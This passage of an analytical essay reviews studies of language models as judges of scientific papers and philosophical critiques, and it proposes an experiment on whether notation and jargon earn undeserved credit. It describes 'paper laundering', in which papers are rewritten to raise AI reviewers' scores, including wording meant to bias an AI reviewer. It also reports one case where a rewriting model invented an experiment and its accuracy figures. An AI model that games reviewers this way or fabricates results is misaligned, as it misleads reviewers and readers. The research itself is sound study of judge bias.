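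To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. This gave them two probabilities for any sentence *s*: *P*(*s*) if a person wrote it and *Q*(*s*) if the model did. For each new abstract, they found the AI share α that maximizes this sum over its sentences:

> Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*s*) + α*Q*(*s*)]

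They counted a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. The method misses authors who thoroughly revise the model's output, so "AI-assisted" here means that the abstract still reads like a model's work.

Their measure of complexity is a standard readability score with its sign reversed:

> Complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Word length dominates this formula. Raising the average word from 1.80 to 2.04 syllables adds 20 points, as much as making every sentence 20 words longer. The score therefore detects jargon but not obscure prose written in short words. "Dahlia's doxastic states are uniformly veridical" scores above 10, which is extremely hard to read. "Dahlia's believing is the place where the ought arrives" scores about −70, which is easy, even though its meaning is unclear.

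The team measured a paper's quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. The table gives the change in the log odds of publication for each extra point of complexity. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Repository | Controls | Other papers | Difference if AI-assisted | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | None | +0.004 | −0.013 | −0.009 |
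| arXiv | Month and field | +0.002 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| bioRxiv | None | +0.002 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| bioRxiv | Month and field | +0.002 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| SSRN | None | +0.008 | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| SSRN | Month and field | +0.006 | −0.009 | −0.003 |

More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication for ordinary papers and a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. On arXiv, without controlling for other factors, a complexity score 20 points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of publication for ordinary papers and 16 percent lower odds for AI-assisted papers.

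Newer papers have had less time to get published, and fields differ in vocabulary and publication rates. Controlling for the month of posting and the field shrinks the arXiv figures to about 4 percent in each direction, or one percentage point for a paper with an even chance of publication. With these controls, the slopes for AI-assisted papers are so close to zero that the rounded figures don't show whether they are all negative, so it is safer to conclude that complexity stopped being a good sign than that it became a bad one.

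The pattern comes mainly from vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured only syllables per word and when they counted promotional words, but a much weaker one for sentence length.

### Publication as a measure of quality

Publication is a rough measure of quality, partly because it takes time. A paper posted in May 2024 had about a month to get published. The team's method for matching preprints to published papers also missed some. When they looked up 50 SSRN papers it had classed as unpublished, they found that five had appeared in journals or conferences.

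A more basic problem is that papers are published when referees approve them, and referees may themselves like long words. If they do, complex papers will get published more often even when they are no better, and this bias explains part of the positive slope for ordinary papers.

The slope for AI-assisted papers also has several possible explanations. In this group, the abstracts with the longest words may be the ones that authors changed least from the model's draft. Referees may dislike prose they recognize as AI-written, or authors who don't revise their abstracts may also be careless in their research.

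To avoid the delay in publication, the team also analyzed about 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A 20-point increase in complexity was associated with ratings 0.10 points higher for ordinary papers and 0.06 points lower for AI-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. These differences are small, and the ratings are still referees' opinions.

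Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. If so, the disguise seems to work badly, since the AI-assisted papers with the most complex abstracts did worst with referees. Referees may still favor complex prose, because a plainer version of the same weak paper might have done even worse, but only a comparison of the two versions could show that.

The results fit the imaginary editor who learns less from notation once anyone can add it easily. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge by the writing may rely more on the author's reputation and university. Sperber thinks this kind of trust protects authors who write obscurely.

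### Papers rewritten for an AI reviewer

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, then had AI reviewers score both the original and rewritten versions. They tested 24 conditions, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

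Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents and raised its score by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition. A score of 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 means marginally above it, so the average gain was a little under a quarter of the distance between the two.

The rewrites changed content as well as style, though Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as cosmetic and call the practice "paper laundering". They gave the rewriting model an AI review of the original paper and told it to address every weakness. In one of the four sets of instructions, they also asked for wording that would bias an AI reviewer.

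The team inspected five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts. But in one paper the model had made up an experiment and its accuracy figures, and in another it had added, unprompted, a theorem without a proof. Lipton and Steinhardt complained of similar additions by human authors, who insert theorems for show.

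Across all 60 papers, the model added an average of 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", per paper and removed 29. It also added 34 emphatic words, such as "robust", and removed 23. Some of the added hedging may have been an improvement, if the original papers claimed too much.

The 0.45-point increase therefore can't be read as the effect of style, but it does show that an author can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing new research. Human referees might have preferred the rewrites too, but Baumann and colleagues report no human ratings of them.

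Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, came closer to isolating style. They had a model polish human-written papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the reported results and other content. In the current version of the study, which uses AI reviewers as recent as GPT-5.5, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10 after the model polished 40 percent of the text. Some of that gain may be deserved, because polishing can make a paper clearer.

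AI reviewers also seem to favor similar papers. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, while AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. Human reviewers hardly agreed with one another either (0.14), so the low agreement with people doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were worse. But an author who learns what raises one model's scores can probably use it to raise another's, whereas learning one human referee's preferences helps little with the next. Rewritten papers tended to gain more from GPT reviewers than from Claude, perhaps because GPT models had done all the rewriting.

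### When people compared the papers

Li and colleagues also tested whether people share the AI reviewers' preferences. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had a model write 100 more on the same topics. The model predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. To keep the comparison fair, the team capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human-written paper. All three AI reviewers scored the model-written papers higher on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points.

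They then chose the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper outscored the human-written one by the most, about 0.8 points on average, and showed them to 13 people with graduate training in computer science. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3 percent, and called the rest ties.

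People chose the human-written paper in 17 judgments and the model-written paper in 10. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the check doesn't show that people prefer human-written papers. It is also weak evidence about the other 85 pairs, because the team picked the 15 where the AI reviewers were most likely to have erred in the model's favor. But it is evidence against the AI reviewers' verdicts on those 15, because most people should have chosen the model-written paper if the 0.8-point gaps had reflected quality.

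### Equations in reviews

A reviewer's comments can show what the reviewer paid attention to. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five AI models review 1,000 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, then compared those reviews with the human ones. They counted a review as engaging with mathematics if it referred directly to a specific equation or formal result. A separate model classified the reviews, and its labels matched the team's own on 96.6 percent of a small test set.

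By this measure, 75.8 percent of GPT-5's reviews engaged with mathematics, compared with 42.7 percent of human reviews. But GPT-5's reviews were 2.7 times as long, so GPT-5 had more chances to mention an equation.

A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose that every 532 words, the average length of a human review, have an independent 42.7 percent chance of engaging with mathematics. A review *k* times as long would then do so with probability 1 − 0.573^*k*, which gives the last column of this table:

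| Reviewer | Average words | Engaged with mathematics | Expected from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 532 | 42.7% | |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 75.8% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1,120 | 68.6% | 69% |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 40.3% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 898 | 32.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 28.6% | 49% |

The length of their reviews alone could explain why GPT-5 and Qwen engaged with mathematics at high rates. The other three models did so less than the length of their reviews would predict. The calculation is crude, since a reviewer who has discussed one equation may be more or less likely to discuss another, but it gives no reason to think that AI reviewers are especially inclined to discuss mathematics.

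Even if AI reviewers really are fascinated by equations, that would not show that they reward them. One reviewer might praise the precision of the idle line in the Dahlia argument, while another might point out that *n* never appears again. Both reviews would count as engaging with mathematics, but only the first gives undeserved credit. Reviewers who examine the notation are also better able to notice that it adds nothing to the argument.

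A judge can also rate a paper higher for its mathematics without mentioning the mathematics. Readers in Eriksson's study gave only a numerical rating, and a meaningless equation still raised it. Reward models return only a score, so a bias toward jargon leaves no comment to inspect. Measuring the effect requires a minimal pair, meaning two versions of the same text that differ only in the equation or jargon.

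### Contradictions noticed but hardly penalized

In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) directly compared AI reviewers' comments with their scores. They altered five numbers in the text of each of 60 machine-learning papers posted since September 2026, so that the text contradicted the rest of the paper. In other versions, they deleted those numbers or removed the experiments section and every table. Three Claude models reviewed the papers and estimated each one's percentile among all submissions.

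At least 92 percent of each model's reviews quoted one or more of the altered numbers. When the models reviewed the unaltered papers, only 6 to 14 percent of reviews happened to contain one of those values. The scores barely moved:

| Reviewer | Typical gap between two reviews of one paper | Five wrong numbers | Five numbers deleted | All evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 4.8 | −2.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
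| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8 | −1.6 | +0.3 | −2.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.1 | −6.3 |

A small penalty for the wrong numbers is defensible, because the correct values were still elsewhere in the paper and a sensible referee might ask for corrections without thinking much less of the research. The scores in the last column are harder to defend. An experimental paper with no experiments should score much lower, but Haiku's average score stayed the same and even Opus deducted only about 6 points.

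Nguyen and Bagci planned to test whether wrong numbers lower a score about as much as missing ones. They would count only reviewers that took off at least 10 points when the evidence was removed. None did, so by their own rule the test was inconclusive.

The judges did better when they saw both versions of a paper side by side. In a pilot with 220 judgments, they preferred the clean paper to the version with five wrong numbers 88 to 94 percent of the time. A judge who scores one paper at a time may recognize an error without knowing how many points to take off for it.

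In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, rewriting raised scores by 5 percent of the scale's range, close to the amount Opus deducted when all the evidence was removed. The comparison is loose because the papers, models and scales differed. But when missing evidence lowers scores so little, even a modest gain from polish can change which paper scores higher.

### From empirical papers to philosophy

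The bias toward polished writing might be smaller in philosophy than in empirical fields. Reviewers of an empirical paper can't watch the experiments, but most of a philosopher's argument is on the page, so a judge has less reason to rely on polish. But the bias might also be larger, because a philosophy paper has no table of results to help a judge score the substance. We can't determine from these studies which difference matters more. SSRN includes work from the humanities, but Kusumegi and colleagues give no separate results for philosophy.

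Rewriting would be harder to assess in philosophy. A model that invents accuracy figures has clearly cheated, but if it adds a reply to an objection, someone would have to judge the argument to know whether the reply answers the objection, as a good referee would ask, or only sounds as if it does.

The planted errors also have no close equivalent in a proof, because one missing symbol can invalidate it, while an empirical paper's main result may survive five wrong figures. Without the box in □*K*, the conclusion of the repaired argument about God's knowledge no longer follows, though the page looks almost exactly as formal.

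An experimenter could use this to test whether judges respond to notation or to reasoning. Some judges would score the valid argument, others the version without the box, and others the valid argument with a line of notation that adds nothing to it. Good judges would score the second version much lower than the first, and the third no higher than the first. The judges' behavior in *PaperAnchor* suggests recording scores as well as comments, because a judge might point out the missing box and still give nearly the same score.

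Li and colleagues also matched papers whose main point was to expose a risk or a failure with papers that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. All three AI reviewers scored the critical papers lower, by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. This may matter more for philosophy than for machine learning, because much of philosophy consists of objections to other people's arguments. If AI judges mark down negative conclusions in general, they will undervalue good objections, however clearly written. But they may have penalized the critical papers only for lacking a new method, which reviewers at machine-learning conferences often look for, and then the penalty might not extend to philosophy.

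## Language models as judges of philosophical critiques

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of philosophical critiques. Each entry pairs a short text defending a view, called a position, with a critique of it and at least one expert's rating of the critique. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is one of the positions. The paper is dated September 2025 and appeared in July 2026, so its models are old by now, but it tests language models on philosophy rather than on chatbot answers or machine-learning papers.

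The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and student coursework, on topics that include ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people rated critiques, but one, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951, so a model's results depend heavily on how well it agrees with her.

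### Where obscurity and padding lose marks

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. *Centrality* is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. The product of the two measures how much the critique damages the position. For example, a critique that casts serious doubt on an essential premise has a centrality of 1 and might have a strength of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.5. *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true.

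A critique gets about 0.5 for *clarity* if a careful reader can make out only its general direction, and 0 if it is nearly impossible to understand even for a reader who knows the subject. *Dead weight* is the share of the text that neither argues, clarifies nor informs. A complaint that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critique names one of them. If added to the best critique of the Dahlia argument, the idle line about *B* and *n* would make up about 15 percent of the words, which suggests a dead-weight score of about 0.15.

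For the *overall* score, raters multiply centrality by strength and then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might drop from 1 to 0.5 if the rest of the critique is unclear, rambling and mistaken, and a critique that makes no sense gets 0.

The rubric needs these adjustments because its other dimensions do little to penalize obscurity and padding. Raters leave incomprehensible passages out of the correctness score, and a wholly incomprehensible critique gets 0.5 for correctness, more than a clear but false one would get. A useless extra sentence usually leaves centrality and strength unchanged. The penalty therefore depends on the rater noticing the problem, and a rater who wrongly believes that an obscure sentence makes a definite point won't apply it.

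The raters had a similar difficulty when a critique was vague but pointed toward a good objection the rater already knew, because it was hard to say whether the critique had actually made it. Sometimes a language model's critique seemed to make a correct point by accident, and later sentences showed a misunderstanding of it. Sperber describes readers who likewise credit an author with their own ideas, but those readers admire the author as a guru, which was not true of the raters.

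### Agreement between the raters

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement between two raters by taking a weighted average of the gaps between their scores, with the overall score given half the weight. On the 209 critiques that Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, the average gap between them was 0.14. The gap between Cooper and GPT-5 was 0.21.

Four people rated all 52 critiques selected for closer study, and two others rated some of them. They scored the critiques first alone and then again after seven or eight hours of discussion. Their first scores differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater, and their final scores by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's scores differed by a mean of 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each person's scores are part of the average and long discussion tends to bring people's views closer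 together. However, the raters were instructed to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique, not just because others disagreed.

Most large disagreements between raters came from different readings of the position or the critique, but a few came from different intuitions. For example, one position was that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78.

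Experts can agree much less than this. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance. The philosophical raters had a detailed rubric, which probably helped them agree.

Agreement between a model and human judges can't reveal a bias they share. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that, on everyday debating topics, a 31-billion-parameter model agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared 12 open-weight models with crowd workers and found weaker agreement, with correlations of at most 0.48 for the best model. If the experts and the 31-billion-parameter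 model all gave extra credit for technical vocabulary, they would agree more than if only the experts did.

### How well the models ranked critiques

To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues take every pair of critiques of the same position. If the judge puts a pair in the right order, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the gap between the expert's two scores, and a tie counts as half of that. They average over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Here are two imaginary judges and three critiques of one position:

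| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Pair in the wrong order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | | |
| First judge | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B and C | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 |
| Second judge | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A and B | 0.50 / 3 = 0.167 |

Each judge reverses one of the three pairs, but the second judge's error is ten times as large because the expert thought A was far better than B. Ordering the critiques by coin flips would give an average error of 0.183.

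These are some of the results on 856 real pairs, with Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard:

| Judge | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |
| Random | 0.173 |

The margins of error are roughly 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. A judge that picks at random loses half the average gap between two critiques, which means the average gap is about 0.35. GPT-5 lost 23 percent of that gap.

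Extended reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 0.111. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning.

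A newer test, in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared models' judgments with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 when it had to give a bare number to 0.050 when it could reason first, and the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B's fell from 0.108 to 0.100. Opus 4.8's 0.050 isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080 because the test sets were different, but newer models seem to be better judges.

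*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that language models are improving steadily on LMCA, an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. A judge's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noise in the experts' ratings limits scores to about 85 in practice. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach that ceiling around August 2027. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a wider index with an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60 percent of that index, and the rest tests logical consistency and decision theory.

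### A bad critique that scored 0.9

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes when rating a 28-word critique of the Dahlia argument. The critique grants that the argument is valid but objects that it doesn't get from facts ("is") to a moral conclusion ("ought"), because the first premise already contains an "ought".

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. You can accept that she thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline without accepting any moral claim, just as you can accept that she believes the Earth is flat without accepting anything about its shape. The moral content comes from the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, which the critique doesn't mention. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

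Obscurity can't explain this, because the experts and Opus 4 both gave the critique 1 for clarity and 0 for dead weight. They also agreed on centrality. But Opus 4 gave it 1 for correctness and 0.9 for strength, while the experts gave it at most 0.2 for correctness and at most 0.1 for strength.

Opus 4 came close to the right answer when it noted that the premise describes a belief, but it then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. People who try to derive an "ought" from an "is" often slip a moral claim into a premise, so the critique resembles a standard objection that works against many arguments. Opus 4 may have given it credit for that resemblance. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical mistake, in which the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing models a few rated examples first made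 them reason more carefully and avoid some of these failures.

The ranking measure might not count such a mistake. If Opus 4 gave the correct critique of the same argument a score of 0.95, it ranked the two critiques correctly and its error on that pair was zero.

### Generous scores for other weak critiques

Like Opus 4, Qwen 3.6-27B overrates weak critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports Qwen's scores for 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The 58 written by other language models averaged 0.72, and 29 percent of them scored at least 0.9. The 42 written by humans averaged 0.62, and 10 percent scored at least 0.9.

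Qwen may have rewarded the fluent, confident tone of model-written prose. But the dataset's creators deliberately included model-written critiques that other LLM judges overrated or disagreed about, so these critiques may have contained more plausible-sounding mistakes. Some of the gap could also reflect the experts' dislike of model-written prose, since they could often guess who had written a critique even though they weren't told.

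After further training on the experts' ratings, Qwen gave none of the 100 critiques a rating of 0.9 or more. Both before and after this training, its ratings barely changed when the researchers paraphrased the critiques, so they didn't depend much on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep the tone, technical vocabulary and any equations, so Qwen could still have favored critiques with those features.

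*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) found that a language model was similarly lenient in a different philosophical task. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions, then judge whether the counterexamples worked. Against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, Opus offered a professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and everyone accepted that. But across 60 counterexamples, the five human judges (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted an average of 32 percent, while Opus accepted 60 percent. Opus disagreed with individual human judges 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

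Opus was judging its own work, which may have made it more lenient. The human judges also disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with Opus. Still, when Opus accepted a poor counterexample about children's make-believe, it cited the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists. A human judge using Cooper and colleagues' rubric would have to ignore that authority.

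Length did not raise Opus's ratings in the same way. Drucker and Mahowald had other models repair a definition after each counterexample for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5.

### Style and quality in the same data

Cooper and colleagues warn that style correlates with quality in their dataset. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote, in a recognizable style, are almost always strong. They suspect a judge could do well by recognizing these differences without following any argument.

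A bias toward notation could improve a judge's results. Suppose a position has one critique with notation, which the expert rates 0.9, and one without, which the expert rates 0.2. A judge that can't evaluate either critique but favors notation will order them correctly and have no error. The published results don't show how often this happens.

The problem affects anyone who uses the data to measure reasoning. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) used LMCA to check whether training a model to avoid risk had side effects on its conceptual reasoning. If such training also changed how prose style affects the model's judgments, its score could change even if its reasoning did not.

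### Five versions of one critique

The dataset would make it fairly easy to run the direct test that is still missing, in which philosophers and current models judge different versions of the same critiques. Each critique would serve as its own control, so differences in style between the strong and weak critiques wouldn't matter.

The experimenter would write each critique in five versions. Here they are for the main point of the correct objection to the Dahlia argument:

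| Version | Text | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a moral claim. | |
| Length-matched | The plain version, plus "Aunt Dahlia has some number of beliefs, and that number is at least one." | Same as plain, or slightly lower |
| Notation added | The plain version, plus the line that defines *B* and *n* | Same as length-matched |
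| Jargon | Premise 2 entails the truth of every deontic proposition in Aunt Dahlia's doxastic corpus. That is a normative claim. | Same as plain, or slightly lower |
| Obscure | In Premise 2, Dahlia's believing is the place where the ought arrives. That is a moral claim. | Much lower |

The extra sentence in the length-matched version has the same content as the line of notation, so any difference in score between that version and the one with notation comes from the symbols. The obscure version replaces the central step of the objection with something nobody can check, so even scoring it as highly as the plain version is a mistake.

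The test should include both strong and weak critiques. In some of the earlier experiments, jargon and neuroscience raised ratings most for circular explanations, and notation might likewise raise ratings most for critiques with gaps in their reasoning. Including both kinds would also let the experimenter express the effect of notation as a share of the difference in ratings between strong and weak critiques.

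A few critiques should need their notation, such as one that proves the conclusion about God's knowledge doesn't follow. Deleting the notation from these should lower their scores. Without these critiques, a judge that penalized every symbol would appear unbiased.

A language model could draft the versions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes prompts for similar tasks, such as making a wrong answer sound authoritative or putting a mathematical solution into textbook format without fixing its errors. Philosophers who aren't among the judges would then check that the jargon version means the same as the plain one, and that they can't agree on a paraphrase of the obscure one. The drafting model should not also be a judge. The critiques printed in the paper, including those of the Dahlia argument, are best left out, because newer models may have been trained on them and their ratings.

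Experiments with LLM judges need two smaller precautions. The layout has to stay the same across versions, because a judge could otherwise give an equation credit for being on its own line. On a subset of Soumik's formatting pairs, four of the LLM judges chose the version with headings and bullet points 73 to 97 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57 percent for two people. The experimenter should also remove file names and other labels, since *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that these alone can shift an LLM judge's scores.

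### How many judges it would take

Each philosopher could rate ten critiques, two in each version, without seeing the same critique twice. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique, so rating ten would take around 100 minutes. Half the philosophers would have formal training, such as graduate courses or publications in logic or probability theory, and half would not. Some of each group would get the full rubric, and the rest would be asked only how good the critique is, because the rubric's warning about dead weight may itself reduce the bias. Journal referees don't usually get such a warning.

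Let *d* be the standardized effect, based on the spread of the differences between each rater's paired scores. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of raters is roughly

> *n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *d*)²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent. The only available estimate for a meaningless equation is Eriksson's 0.22, which gives (2.80 / 0.22)², or about 162 raters. An effect half that size would require four times as many, about 648.

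That calculation assumes that each rater gives one score per version. With two scores per version, some of the noise averages out. If all the noise is independent, *d* rises to 0.22 × √2, or 0.31, and 81 raters are enough. Showing that formal training makes a difference takes more raters, because the experimenter has to compare two groups. If the untrained philosophers showed the whole effect and the trained ones showed none, each group would need about 162 raters. That is feasible in principle, since 497 philosophers took part in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, but few people volunteer to referee for 100 minutes.

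Models can rate every version of every critique in separate sessions, so the relevant sample size is the number of critiques. With a thousand ratings of one critique, we would know precisely how a model scores that critique but not how it scores others. With all 1,461 critiques in LMCA, the same formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.07.

### Which results would count

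Judges would show a bias toward formalism most clearly if, across many critiques, they gave the notation version a higher average score than the length-matched one. If they scored both above the plain version by the same amount, they would be rewarding length. If trained philosophers ignored the notation and untrained readers rewarded it, the result would match the difference between scientists and other readers in Eriksson's experiment. The opposite result would suggest that training in logic makes people prefer symbols.

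A null result would be evidence against the bias only if the estimate were precise. With 162 raters and one score per version, the 95% interval extends about 0.15 to either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out an effect as large as Eriksson's, but not one of 0.1.

The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance, and the obvious choice is notation against its length-matched control. If four comparisons were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to about 19 percent. Dividing the significance threshold by four would fix that, but would raise the number of raters needed from 162 to about 230.

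The subscores could help explain a bias. A judge that gives the notation version a higher overall score and records no dead weight has probably mistaken the line for part of the argument. If the judge records the dead weight but still raises the overall score, it has rewarded a line it identified as useless, and an instruction to look for padding is unlikely to help.

High scores for the obscure version would be the hardest result to interpret. A philosopher who already knows the right objection to the Dahlia argument could read it into "the place where the ought arrives" and give the critique credit for it. The experimenter could check for this by asking the judges, after scoring the critique, to write down what it claims. If they all wrote the same correct objection, the sentence would be less obscure than intended. If judges who scored it highly gave confident but conflicting accounts,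 they would be crediting the author with their own ideas.

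## What selecting for a judge's approval does to a small bias

Suppose the experiment with five versions of each critique finds that a judge gives a little undeserved credit for notation. How much harm this does depends on how people use the judge's scores, and a simple model shows how widely the harm can vary. Let *q* be a text's quality and *f* its *ornament*, meaning formalism, jargon or obscurity that does no work in the argument. The judge's score is

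> *s* = *q* + *b* × *f* + *e*

where *e* is random error and *b* is the bias, the number of points that one unit of ornament adds to the score. Here *b* is 0.2, so the judge gives five units of ornament as much credit as one unit of quality.

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

An editor has 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's quality, plus 0.2 times its ornament, plus error. If these three vary independently across drafts, each on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.2² + 1), or about 1.43. One unit of ornament then raises a score by 0.2/1.43 = 0.14 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in the 2015 experiment that controlled for length.

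The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. To find how much of each ingredient the winning draft has, multiply 2.51 by that ingredient's covariance with the score and divide by 1.43:

> Quality: 2.51 × 1 / 1.43 ≈ 1.76
> Ornament: 2.51 × 0.2 / 1.43 ≈ 0.35

With an unbiased judge, the winner's quality would average 1.77, so the bias lowers that average by less than 0.02. Random error lowers it much more, since the average would be 2.46 without random error. This editor should therefore average several scores for each draft before worrying about the bias.

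Choosing from more drafts doesn't change the proportions. The highest-rated of 10,000 would average 2.70 for quality and 0.54 for ornament, still five to one.

The result depends on how much the drafts differ in ornament. If ornament had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the winner would average 7.2 units of ornament and only 1.45 of quality. The result also depends on ornament being unrelated to quality. If better drafts tended to be plainer, with a correlation of −0.3 between quality and ornament, the winner would have 0.18 units less ornament than the average draft, even though the judge favors ornament. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several answers makes a trait more common if answers with the trait are overrepresented at the top of the judge's ranking. A bias toward the trait is only one possible reason for that.

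### A writer who can add ornament

Now suppose that a writer knows what the judge likes and decides how much quality and ornament to put in. Each costs effort, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The writer maximizes the expected score minus the cost:

> *q* + *b* × *f* − *c*_q × *q*²/2 − *c*_f × *f*²/2

A little more quality adds 1 point per unit to the score and costs *c*_q × *q* per unit, so the writer stops when the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to ornament, which adds only *b* points per unit. This gives

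> *q* = 1/*c*_q
> *f* = *b*/*c*_f

If *c*_q is 1 and *c*_f is 0.05, the writer produces 1 unit of quality and 4 of ornament. Suppose also that each unit of ornament lowers true quality by 0.3 units, because it hides errors that someone would otherwise have fixed. The judge's expected score is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, but the text's true value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. A blank page would have a higher true value, 0, but the judge would score it lower. If ornament lowered true quality at the same rate in the 100 drafts, the winner would still have a true value of about 1.65.

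The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Quality | Ornament | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Ornament costs as much as quality (*c*_f = 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Half the bias (*b* = 0.1) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Ornament hides no errors | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Judge rewards only the first unit of ornament | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
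| Total cost can't exceed 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.98 | 1.34 | −0.15 |

The result depends on ornament being easy to add and on the damage it does. The ease is realistic now that a language model can write an equation in seconds, and it may help explain why complex prose stopped being a good sign in AI-assisted scientific papers. The damage of 0.3 is an invented number, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Ornament that only wastes the reader's time would do much less harm.

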